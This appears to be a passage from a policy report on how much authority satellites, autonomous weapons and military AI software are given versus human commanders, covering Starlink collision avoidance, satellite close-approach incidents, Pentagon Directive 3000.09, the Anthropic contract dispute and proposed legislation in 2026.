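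| Response to an approaching satellite | Hours to days | Wasted fuel, or a lost satellite | Operators and commanders, though China may have automated part of it |
| Missile warning | Minutes | A missed attack, or a war over a false alarm | Software detects, crews judge, political leaders choose the response |
| Counterspace action | Days if planned, minutes if in reply | Debris and a wider war | Senior commanders and political leaders |

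Governments publish little about who holds authority in the last four rows, so those entries are partly inference. In one published account, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, an Air Force officer running an air battle "doesn't have the authority to execute a space or cyber effect" and instead prepares options for a general.

The consequences of a mistake explain the division of labour much better than the time available does. Missile warning allows the least time of any decision in the table but is among the least automated, while collision avoidance is among the most automated even though it allows more time than most.

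A single event can also involve two very different decisions. When someone jams a satellite signal, a receiver can switch frequency without human approval, because the worst outcome is a poor connection. Bombing the jammer means attacking a place where people may be working. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) reports that jamming of GPS and similar signals has become rampant, so militaries constantly face the decision to switch frequency.

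Counterspace action covers a similar range. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) tracks five methods across 13 countries: satellites that approach other satellites, missiles fired from the ground, electronic warfare, directed energy such as lasers, and cyberattacks. It found that countries at war have so far used only non-destructive methods.

### Does physics rule out a human decision?

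The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, one of two essays on the subject that the online magazine ran in 2026, imagines an American early-warning satellite with "mere seconds" to escape an attacker. It blames a "massive light-time delay" between the satellite and the ground, but gives no figure. The satellite is in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where it keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. Radio signals travel at about 300,000 km a second, so the delay is easy to work out:

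36,000 ÷ 300,000 = 0.12 seconds

The warning takes 0.12 seconds to come down and the command another 0.12 seconds to go up. That delay would matter to someone steering by joystick, but it doesn't affect whether a commander has time to think. The essay also counts the time people need to read a screen, analyse the geometry and get approval from their superiors. Those steps could easily take several minutes, but that delay comes from procedure, which a military can change.

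Gaps in contact are a more serious limit, mainly for lower satellites. A satellite a few hundred kilometres up circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and stays in view of any one ground station for roughly ten minutes. Between passes, its operators can reach it only through another station or a relay satellite. A geostationary satellite, which sits above a fixed point on the equator, is in view of the same stations all day. The essay's example is geostationary, which makes human control unusually easy to maintain.

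Processing takes time as well. A telescope needs darkness and a clear sky, and software may need several observations before it can detect that a satellite has fired its engine.

If an attacker really is seconds away, taking the person out of the decision may not save the satellite. Suppose it weighs three tonnes and its thrusters push with a force of 30 newtons, which gives an acceleration of 0.01 metres per second squared. Ignoring the complications of orbital motion, the distance it moves is half the acceleration times the square of the time:

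In ten seconds: ½ × 0.01 × 10² = 0.5 metres

In ten minutes: ½ × 0.01 × 600² = 1,800 metres

A computer that reacted instantly would move the satellite by only half a metre. But some protective steps work in seconds, such as closing a shutter over a sensor when a laser hits it. Software should take those steps by itself, since an operator can reopen the shutter.

How long people have depends mostly on how the threat travels:

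| Threat | Signal delay, one way | Time before the danger arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a satellite 300 km up | Under 0.01 seconds | About 3 minutes |
| Missile fired at a geostationary satellite | 0.12 seconds | About 5 hours |
| Another satellite's approach in low orbit | Under 0.01 seconds | Hours to weeks |
| Spacecraft travelling to the Moon's vicinity | 1.3 seconds | Usually days |

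The first figure comes from India's 2019 test, in which a missile destroyed an Indian satellite. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said the operation took three minutes. The five-hour figure is the time a spacecraft takes to coast from low orbit to geostationary orbit along the most fuel-efficient path, and a more powerful rocket could get there sooner.

Only the case in the first row leaves too little time for a careful decision. Even then, the satellite owner's only urgent choice is whether to try to dodge. Deciding whether to retaliate can wait until after the impact, when there will be better evidence of who fired.

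In cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon, signal delay makes remote piloting awkward but hardly affects a decision about a spacecraft that took three days to arrive. The Moon is a bigger problem because it blocks radio contact with anything behind it unless a relay satellite is in place.

The Space Review essay has a stronger argument about jamming. If an enemy cuts the link, the satellite must act alone or do nothing, however short the normal delay. That is a good reason to delegate protective steps in advance, such as pointing the solar panels at the Sun and avoiding collisions, but a poor reason to delegate attacks. If losing contact gave a satellite permission to attack, a broken antenna or enemy jamming during a crisis could release it from human control.

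### Starlink's automatic manoeuvres

Collision avoidance is the best evidence that people will accept delegating decisions to machines in space. SpaceX (2026) told the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, that one generation of its Starlink internet satellites performed 65,137 manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, and the next generation performed 142,015. The total of 207,152 is about 1,140 a day. Pultarova (2026) explains in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* that the satellites avoid collisions autonomously. The total for the past year was over 355,000 manoeuvres.

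A Starlink satellite normally moves to avoid a collision when the calculated chance of one is above 3 in 10 million. SpaceX says the industry standard is 1 in 10,000, which is about 300 times higher.

Twelve people on eight-hour shifts could review all of these manoeuvres, at five minutes each or about 95 hours of work a day, but they would have almost nothing to contribute. At SpaceX's threshold, an operator would have to ignore more than three million encounters before expecting a single collision, so a reviewer who refused every borderline manoeuvre could go years before a collision revealed the mistake.

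Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international association for space safety, told Pultarova that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" because nobody can accurately predict air drag, and so nobody can accurately predict where two satellites will be. Each unnecessary dodge burns fuel and shortens the satellite's life.

Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, worries that the small risk remaining after each manoeuvre adds up when machines make so many of them. He puts that risk at about one in a million and expects Starlink to reach a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027, which would mean a 63% chance of at least one collision. His estimate must be too high for many recent manoeuvres, because the satellites now move when the risk is already below one in a million. But even if the remaining risk were one in ten million, the chance of a collision over a million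 manoeuvres would still be about 10%.

When another company's satellite crosses Starlink's orbits, SpaceX and that company often agree that the other operator will handle any manoeuvre well in advance and SpaceX will take over closer to the encounter. Both get a chance to prevent a collision without having to telephone each other. This works only if operators share their planned paths. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither their paths nor their contact details.

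Starlink satellites made 1,057 manoeuvres in six months to avoid one Chinese government satellite, Yaogan-36 04C. Western analysts generally regard the Yaogan series as military reconnaissance satellites, but the collision-avoidance software needs only the two orbits and their margins of error, and would treat a dead rocket stage the same way.

The success of automated collision avoidance doesn't carry over to the use of force. Software that decided whether to disable an approaching satellite would have to work out what its owner wanted, which can't be determined from its orbit. The consequences of a mistake are also very different. SpaceX can accept a system that nearly always moves satellites unnecessarily, because each mistake uses only a little fuel. A weapon that fired at a 3 in 10 million chance of hostility would attack almost everything that came near it.

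Dodging another satellite is less routine when that satellite's operators can respond. If they learn the threshold that triggers a dodge, they can repeatedly drift close, making the target waste fuel or leave the position it needs to do its job.

China may already have automated its response to such approaches. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (2024), a US Air Force research centre, describes an approach in February 2022 by an American inspection satellite, GSSAP-3, to two Chinese satellites. Either the Chinese satellites detected it autonomously or their operators correctly anticipated it. The institute thinks that studying earlier American approaches has probably helped China write software that recognises them and orders a manoeuvre. American analysts couldn't tell whether a person or a program had ordered the Chinese manoeuvre, so they couldn't know whether it was meant as a signal.

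### Inspection, repair and attack can look the same

A craft sent to repair a satellite has to find it, match its orbit and move in slowly, and so does one sent to photograph or damage it. As The Space Review notes in an article on Chinese satellites, the tracking and guidance equipment used for servicing could also steer a craft into its target. CEPA's *Rogue Russia Menaces Humanity’s Future in Outer Space* makes the same point about debris removal, because anything that can grab junk and drag it out of orbit can do the same to a working satellite.

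Some close approaches between satellites are harmless. China's SJ-17 moved close to a Chinese communications satellite, Chinasat 1C, apparently to find out why it had developed a fault, according to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*. A more worrying case came in January 2020, when two Russian satellites, Kosmos-2542 and Kosmos-2543, manoeuvred near an American reconnaissance satellite. Six months later, Kosmos-2543 fired a high-speed projectile into space, according to the Arms Control Association. Anyone who had assumed in January that it was only an inspector would have misjudged its capabilities, though they may still have been right about what it was doing at the time.

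U.S. satellites also approach other countries' satellites. In April 2025, trackers predicted that USA-271 would pass about 33 km from China's TJS-15, according to China in Space's *U.S. Spy Satellites Buzz Chinese Spacecraft*. American officers can hardly treat every Chinese approach as the start of an attack if they want other countries to treat American approaches as inspections.

Past satellite moves offer little help in telling attacks from harmless maneuvers. An analysis covered by Breaking Defense's *Suspect in space* (2026) counted 75 unusual moves by Chinese satellites in nearly ten years, and none is known to have been an attack. At 95% confidence, zero attacks in 75 cases is compatible with an attack rate as high as almost 4%, assuming the future resembles those mostly peaceful years. Software trained on these moves would have no known attacks to learn from. Human analysts don't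 have any either, but they can consider an ultimatum, a troop movement or a telephone call. The Stanford Space Law Society's article describes judging an adversary's intentions in space as one of the most demanding tasks in intelligence analysis.

Some manoeuvres may be meant to confuse observers. Butler, a US officer, argues in Aviation Week's *Concerns Grow Over Chinese Space Maneuvering Capability* that China is deliberately showing that it can break the American targeting cycle. A satellite that accelerates unexpectedly forces its trackers to find it again. But it might be moving to avoid an attack, so this behaviour doesn't establish intent either.

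#### Cosmos 2612 and ICEYE-X36

The uncertainty was especially public in October 2026, when Russia's Cosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36, a US-registered radar satellite owned by the Finnish company ICEYE. Ukraine's military uses ICEYE's satellites, but a Ukrainian official said it was unclear whether the military used this one (Novelly, 2026, *Russia nears U.S. satellite, raising alarm about intent*).

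According to Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026), Cosmos 2612 raised its orbit on 29 September, largely reversed the change on 11 October, made smaller adjustments from 13 to 15 October, and came closest to the American satellite on 17 October. LeoLabs, a company that tracks satellites, told Novelly that the two satellites were more than 200 miles apart on the Thursday and about three miles apart on the Friday.

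The approach took 18 days from the first manoeuvre. In the last full day before the satellites met, they closed the gap at an average of about eight miles an hour. At that rate, the remaining three miles would have taken around 20 minutes. From 300 metres away, a sudden burn that added five metres a second could have caused a collision in one minute. People therefore need to make the important choices while the other satellite is still far away and they have plenty of time, because they will have almost none at the end.

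Nobody has established how close the Russian satellite came. Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* puts the distance at less than a kilometre, and according to Space Scout it may have been a few hundred metres. The 26-metre figure in The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026) comes from online tracking services. It is much more precise than public orbit data usually allows, so it shows that the satellites were very close but shouldn't be taken literally.

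The purpose is even less clear. LeoLabs called the approach apparently deliberate but added that "the intent remains uncertain". Space Scout suspects Russia was demonstrating that it could attack a Western satellite, perhaps to intimidate companies that help Ukraine. That is plausible, but inspecting the radar up close would have required much the same flight. Space Scout also calls it the first known close rendezvous with a target that hadn't consented, though that claim depends on what counts as close.

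The American response didn't depend on knowing the purpose of the move. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘The West can’t stop me’* that Washington complained at the United Nations that Russia had deliberately moved the satellite "dangerously" close. Eckel reports in *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby* that officials called the move "deliberately reckless". A government can fairly object to dangerous flying whatever the operator intended, but it would need a much better idea of the intent to justify disabling the satellite.

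#### Damage to everyone else

A mistaken attack in orbit can harm countries that had nothing to do with the dispute. Weapons tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, and 2,773 of them are still in orbit, according to the Secure World Foundation's 2026 report. Every operator with satellites at the same altitudes as the debris has to avoid it. CSIS's *Is There a Path to Counter Russia's Space Weapons* warns that the debris or radiation from some weapons could destroy hundreds or thousands of satellites besides the target.

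Losing a missile-warning satellite is dangerous in a different way, because a nuclear power that can't see whether missiles are coming may assume that they are. This makes it especially risky to attack a warning satellite, and also risky to mistake a malfunction for an attack.

### An approach to a warning satellite

In a hypothetical case, a foreign satellite in the geostationary belt fires its engine and starts drifting at 100 km a day towards an American missile-warning satellite 600 km away. The case is plausible. Russia's Luch/Olymp came within 30 km of China's TJS-3 in 2019, as Defense One reported, and some observers believe the TJS series tests missile-warning sensors. American warning satellites also share the belt with the Chinese satellites whose unusual moves Breaking Defense described.

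On the first day, software can do nearly everything. It detects the burn, predicts the new path, points more telescopes at the visitor and raises an alert. A mistake at this stage wastes some telescope time. An analyst then has to consider why the visitor might have moved. It could be heading for an empty position on the far side, or for a different satellite.

When the approaching spacecraft is three days and 300 km away, someone has to decide whether to contact the other government. Software can draft the message, but sending it reveals how well the United States can track the spacecraft, and staying silent may suggest that the United States doesn't object. An officer would normally want diplomats involved in that decision.

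At 100 km, with a day left, a commander must decide whether to move the warning satellite. Moving it makes an attack harder, but uses fuel and may temporarily reduce coverage of part of the Earth. If tension is already high, a rival might notice the gap or wonder why the United States is repositioning its warning system. Software can calculate the fuel use and the change in coverage, but it can't determine how the rival's leaders will interpret the move.

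The same commander should decide now what the satellite may do if the visitor suddenly accelerates. Sensible actions might include recording everything, closing the sensor's shutter if a laser hits it, and making a small burn in a direction already checked for other satellites. Once the visitor is within a kilometre, software carries out those instructions, because a person who only then began to decide would be too late.

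Suppose a spacecraft approaches a missile-warning satellite, and the satellite then stops transmitting. The spacecraft may have attacked it, hit it by accident or had nothing to do with the failure. Operators can check the last data and whether other satellites are working, and they can use radar to look for missiles. Only political leaders should decide whether to treat the loss of signal as an act of war. They will have to do so knowing that warning systems can be wrong, as in 1983, when the Soviet system that Stanislav Petrov was monitoring falsely reported a US missile attack.

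The leaders don't need to retaliate within seconds. Destroying the visitor wouldn't restore the lost satellite, and the debris could endanger others in the belt. Speed would matter if the visitor were about to attack a second warning satellite, but drifting there would take it hours or days.

### How much authority should a satellite have?

The claim that humans will soon have no time to decide is older than today's AI. In 2010 General William Shelton, who went on to lead Air Force Space Command, said that a future war in space would require automated situational awareness with humans out of the loop, according to The Space Review's *Space sensemaking and space domain understanding*. The article comes from ExoAnalytic, which sells automated satellite tracking, and says that time for operator-in-the-loop decisions is "rapidly disappearing". Shelton was asking for automatic knowledge of what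 is in orbit, which is possible without letting a machine attack anything.

The essay that calls human control physically impossible proposes something more moderate than that premise suggests. Military doctrine would define when a satellite may act alone, hardware would limit what it can do, and commanders would review a tamper-proof record once contact returns. The essay accepts that nobody can delegate "strategic authority and command responsibility". These proposals are good for evasive manoeuvres, but reviewing a record afterwards is much less adequate for an attack, because the other side may already have responded.

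The second essay, The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, describes software that allocates bandwidth, satellite images and connections in milliseconds, following rules that people wrote months earlier. During a crisis, it may determine which military unit or hospital stays online. The essay considers this speed necessary but objects that nobody can later establish why the software chose as it did.

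The essay recommends recording the system's observations, its confidence in them, the options it scored, and the model version. It also recommends that a named person be able to override the software and be accountable for the result. This is probably the more urgent of the two essays, since the software is already in use and a unit that loses its connection under fire may lose lives. However, the records would help investigators afterwards more than they would help the unit at the time.

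Pat Biltgen of Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that does AI work for the military, thinks human supervision can itself become a danger. In Defense One's *As space becomes more crowded, Space Force turns to AI*, Biltgen imagines an integrated network worth billions of dollars, with a junior operator alone on duty on Christmas Eve. The operator is tired and overwhelmed with data, and has a big red button that would "Turn off the United States".

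Biltgen is right that an exhausted person is a poor safeguard, but the nightmare scenario also depends on someone having given the most junior person on shift enormous power. A commander could fix that by taking away the button, requiring two people to press it, or keeping a rested senior officer on call. Biltgen's argument is stronger for routine work such as avoiding collisions, where an exhausted person could easily spoil a manoeuvre that software had calculated correctly.

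At the same event, Seth Whitworth, then a senior Space Force official for cyber and data, asked what level of trust would allow one guardian, as the service calls its members, to review 10, 20 or 1,000 objects. Over an eight-hour shift, the guardian would have 48 minutes, 24 minutes or 29 seconds per object. Software could pick out the strangest ten of the 1,000, but the guardian would then have to trust its decision to leave out the other 990.

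ExoAnalytic's figures show how much reliability that trust requires. Its automated tracking has four steps, each with 99% confidence, which the company multiplies to get about 96% for the whole chain. By that measure, about 40 of Whitworth's 1,000 objects would have an error somewhere. If each step were only 90% reliable, the overall figure would fall to 65.6%, and 344 objects would have an error. A guardian might accept 96% for deciding where to look next, but neither figure would be good enough for deciding what to attack.

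In *Agentic AI* (2026), retired Space Force generals Armagno and Crider call for AI agents that would let satellites detect threats, coordinate their manoeuvres and carry out orders in a domain where "milliseconds can determine mission success or failure". They also insist that humans must keep "ultimate decision authority" within the kill chain. These demands are compatible if the agents look after the satellites and people decide on attacks.

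Space-based missile defence will make that line harder to maintain. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, is due to demonstrate interceptors in orbit by 2028. Operators would have only a few minutes to hit a missile while its engine is still burning, so the case for automatic firing is much stronger than it is when a satellite approaches. But an interceptor that can hit a missile might also be able to hit a satellite, and other countries will have to guess which targets its software is allowed to attack. *Decisions without deciders* warns that an adversary would struggle to infer American intentions from a process that even insiders find hard to reconstruct.

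Self-defence raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. Armagno and Crider don't specify where looking after a satellite ends and the kill chain begins. Suppose a warning satellite automatically jams the sensors of any spacecraft that comes within ten kilometres. Its owners would call this protection, but it is also a counterspace action, and the approaching spacecraft may only be there to take photographs.

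## What do military rules and laws now require?

As of December 2026, no US law or published policy requires a person to approve every attack that a weapon makes. The main US rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012 and took its present form in January 2023. In June 2026 the president ordered the directive rewritten, and Congress has spent much of the year considering whether to turn parts of it into law.

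### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The best-known sentence in the Department of Defense directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

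Neither passage specifies how much judgment is appropriate. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US lawmakers, explains that the standard means people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search one valley for mobile missile launchers between midnight and 2 a.m., after checking that nobody lives there. At 1:15 the drone finds a launcher and destroys it. This could meet the requirement for human judgment because the commander decided how, when, where and why to use force, even though no one saw or approved that particular target. The Congressional Research Service states that the requirement doesn't mean there is a human in the loop.

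In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said the Pentagon maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such statement, and it allows weapons that choose their own targets. The official's claim is true only if being "in the loop" means deciding to switch the weapon on.

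The standard is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's surroundings. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a ship's gun facing a missile needs different rules from a drone hunting vehicles near a town. But a standard with no minimum is hard to violate, because a commander accused of using too little judgment can nearly always reply that the level was appropriate.

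The directive is more definite about time and place, requiring a weapon to complete its attack within the period and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. The drone in the valley therefore has to stop at 2 a.m., and it can't follow a launcher into the next valley without asking. Tests must also give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which the directive says doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

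None of this bans any kind of weapon. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification study on automation bias, ran the Pentagon office that handled the 2023 revision. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) makes the same point about lethal autonomous weapons and notes that many news reports get this wrong.

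### The senior review

A weapon that selects its own targets normally needs approval from three senior officials before the Pentagon formally develops it, and again before troops use it. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the head of research in the first review and the head of acquisition in the second.

The first review covers the weapon's plans. The design must allow for human judgment, limit the time and area of an attack, and account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the developers must have shown that trained operators can use the weapon lawfully, that it resists tampering, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's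 data or surroundings that might make it fail.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, and so are the supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles. But an operator who selects a group of targets for a semi-autonomous weapon must choose a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks, and not just a model of tank. If an operator tells a drone to destroy any tank of a certain model it finds, the drone selects its own targets and needs the review.

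The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only the approvals, so the weapon must still allow appropriate human judgment. That requirement offers some protection, but a waiver removes the review in which officials would check whether the weapon meets it.

The directive is also weak on updates. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, but the directive doesn't define "substantially". This mattered less when weapons software changed every few years. If new AI models reach troops as fast as Hegseth's strategy requires, officials could have to decide several times a year whether the same weapon needs another review.

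Outsiders have little means of checking the reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon said it could not comment on reviews of particular weapons. Congress can see more, because the defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of autonomous-weapon waivers, a provision the Institute for Law & AI lists among the act's notable parts.

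### Software and satellites outside the directive

The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or systems that aren't weapon systems. It also binds only the Defense Department, so it would not cover a drone that the CIA operated on its own. Applied to the systems in earlier examples, the rules work out roughly like this:

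| System | Does the directive cover it? | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that hunts launchers by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot chose | Yes | No |
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles | Yes | No, if a person supervises it |
| Maven recommending a building to strike | Probably not | No |
| Software that points telescopes at satellites | No | No |
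| Satellite that automatically jams any spacecraft that comes close | Probably | Probably not |
| Cyberattack that disables a satellite | No | No |

The directive's most important gap concerns Maven. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly enough to include the equipment a weapon depends on, so lawyers could argue that software feeding targets directly to one launcher is part of the weapon. That argument is harder to make for Maven, which more than 100,000 people use for many purposes. The directive therefore has detailed rules for missiles that find their own targets, but very few for software that identifies targets for officers, even though it could mistake a school for a naval building.

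Even for the missile, the directive mainly addresses attacks that nobody intended. If an officer selects a building from an outdated record and the weapon hits that building, the weapon has worked as designed. The directive doesn't specify how long the officer should review a recommendation, how recent the evidence must be, or whether to consult a second source.

Commanders may not use a weapon outside its approved role, which limits how they can connect software such as Maven to weapons. If the software chose a target and sent it straight to a semi-autonomous missile, without an operator selecting it, the software and missile together would function as an autonomous weapon, and the commander would need specific approval. But if an operator looks at the target for even five seconds and accepts it, the missile still counts as semi-autonomous.

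In orbit, the directive applies only to satellites that carry weapons. An unarmed inspection satellite may approach another country's spacecraft autonomously without falling under the directive, even if that country finds the approach alarming. A jammer used as a weapon probably falls under it, because the directive covers non-kinetic force, which doesn't physically strike its target. But the directive exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons from senior review if they target equipment and comply with a separate policy on non-lethal weapons. A satellite with an automatic jammer might qualify for this exemption, even though jamming a missile-warning satellite could cause a nuclear crisis.

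Supervised weapons can skip the senior review if they provide "local defense" of crewed bases or platforms, even from some distance away. Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors might qualify when protecting an air base, but it would be hard to describe protecting a whole country as "local defense."

Just Security wants the Pentagon to clarify how the rules apply to AI agents, which can plan and carry out multi-step tasks. An agent might task a drone, interpret its images, compare two ways of attacking and give a commander the result. None of those steps fires a weapon, so the agent doesn't clearly fit any of the definitions. Adding it to the list of weapons would be clumsy, because much ordinary planning software might then need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. A separate rule for software that nominates targets would be more practical.

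### The "any lawful use" order and the Anthropic dispute

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Under such a clause, the military can use a supplier's AI for anything the law allows, and the supplier can't add its own restrictions.

Anthropic objected because it wanted to keep two limits on the use of its model Claude, one against mass domestic surveillance and the other against fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology on 27 February, the same day he gave the final order for the Iran campaign. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it.

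Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public position. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The rulings dealt with how the government may treat a supplier and didn't decide how much control people must keep over weapons.

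The Pentagon and its supplier both had serious arguments. The Pentagon doesn't want a private company deciding which lawful operations its officers may carry out, perhaps in the middle of a war. An elected government can claim to represent the public, which a company's board can't. But "any lawful use" is a meaningful limit only if the law restricts the use in question. US law doesn't generally ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target, so a supplier that gives up its own limits is relying mostly on a policy the Pentagon can change.

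OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and published a clause stating that its AI won't independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause sounds similar to Anthropic's limit, but it may prohibit much less than most readers would assume, because the directive requires human judgment and not human control of each strike.

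### New doctrine, and an order to rewrite the directive

The Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine in April. Bloomberg reported that, under the doctrine, AI would start actions while people monitor it. This would move people from in the loop to on the loop for part of the targeting cycle if those actions include strikes, but the change would be much smaller if they mean sending a drone for another look at a suspicious vehicle. Doctrine guides how officers plan and fight but doesn't cancel the directive, so a weapon that attacked targets chosen by AI would still need the appropriate approval.

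On 5 June, Trump signed a National Security Presidential Memorandum on AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. It also required agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. This extended the principle behind the Anthropic dispute to other suppliers and agencies.

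The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's memorandum of October 2024. The framework accompanying Biden's memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Part of that protection remains in law, because the defence act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for people to act before a nuclear order takes effect.

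The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the new memorandum aims to speed up adoption of AI that is robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of giving only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. How much the memorandum changes human control of weapons depends mainly on the rewritten directive.

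The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new directive, so the 2023 version is still the public one. The Pentagon may have finished a revision and kept it internal, though the law would then require it to notify Congress within 30 days. The old rules stay in force until a replacement takes effect, even if the Pentagon missed the deadline.

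Lawmakers disagree about how much to worry. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth asking what the Pentagon was considering in the update. He told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, pointed out that new technology can make a policy obsolete within six months. Horowitz was less concerned about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect accurate weapons, but it offers less assurance that software will recommend the right targets.

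### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command doesn't exist yet. A memo of 30 November set targets of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for starting limited operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

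A command of this type needs authorisation from Congress. The memo says that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. That might let the organisation begin work, but without the powers that only Congress can grant.

The memo defines the command's mission as building and using large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. That mission doesn't determine who approves a strike, and many of those systems could have a person in the loop. But the command could influence how strikes are approved through its training and the drones it buys. If it orders thousands of drones that one person can supervise only as a group, returning to individual approval later will be expensive.

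### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote a set of rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main requirements:

- people must be able to supervise the systems, and to intervene or shut them down
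- a fail-safe must let people take manual control
- the people in control must get enough data to monitor what the system is doing
- the system must keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- the Pentagon must record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place
- AI must not make a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The text would also put the directive's senior review into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it by signing a new directive. The text would require the military to give commanders and operators "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added that language, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

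These rules are stricter than the directive, but they don't clearly require a human in the loop. A weapon that chose its own targets could satisfy all of them if an operator watched and had a working stop button. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. NOTUS also reports that the bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when AI is used to plan attacks, but doesn't explain what that judgment would look like. The bill would therefore extend the standard to some decision support without clarifying it.

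The record-keeping rule may be the most useful part. Investigators of a mistaken strike could see whether the software had suggested the target, what it had relied on and, if the records were detailed enough, how old the evidence was. Near misses such as the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo should be recorded too, since nobody was hurt and the military might otherwise have little reason to study them.

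The text makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work in realistic conditions. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, which could leave too few people to read the records.

The nuclear ban would cover only the decision to launch. AI could still analyse a missile warning, suggest targets and draft a recommendation. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left that out. In a false alarm like the one Petrov faced, the ban would leave the decision to a person but would not stop software from misleading that person.

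### The House version and the HALO Act

The House proposals were more limited. The subcommittee proposals published by the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents, an update of the policy on autonomous systems, and a framework for deploying AI models quickly.

The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, is a separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff (S. 4697) that goes further than either. It would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. That commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". The military would keep records of what the system and its operators did, and operators would get prompt feedback on the quality of the data the system was using.

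Under its rules, an armed drone that loses contact with its operators must not attack any target that an authorised person hadn't already selected. This requirement covers every uncrewed platform, so it should apply to an armed satellite too. The satellite still wouldn't be allowed to choose its own targets if an enemy jammed its radio link.

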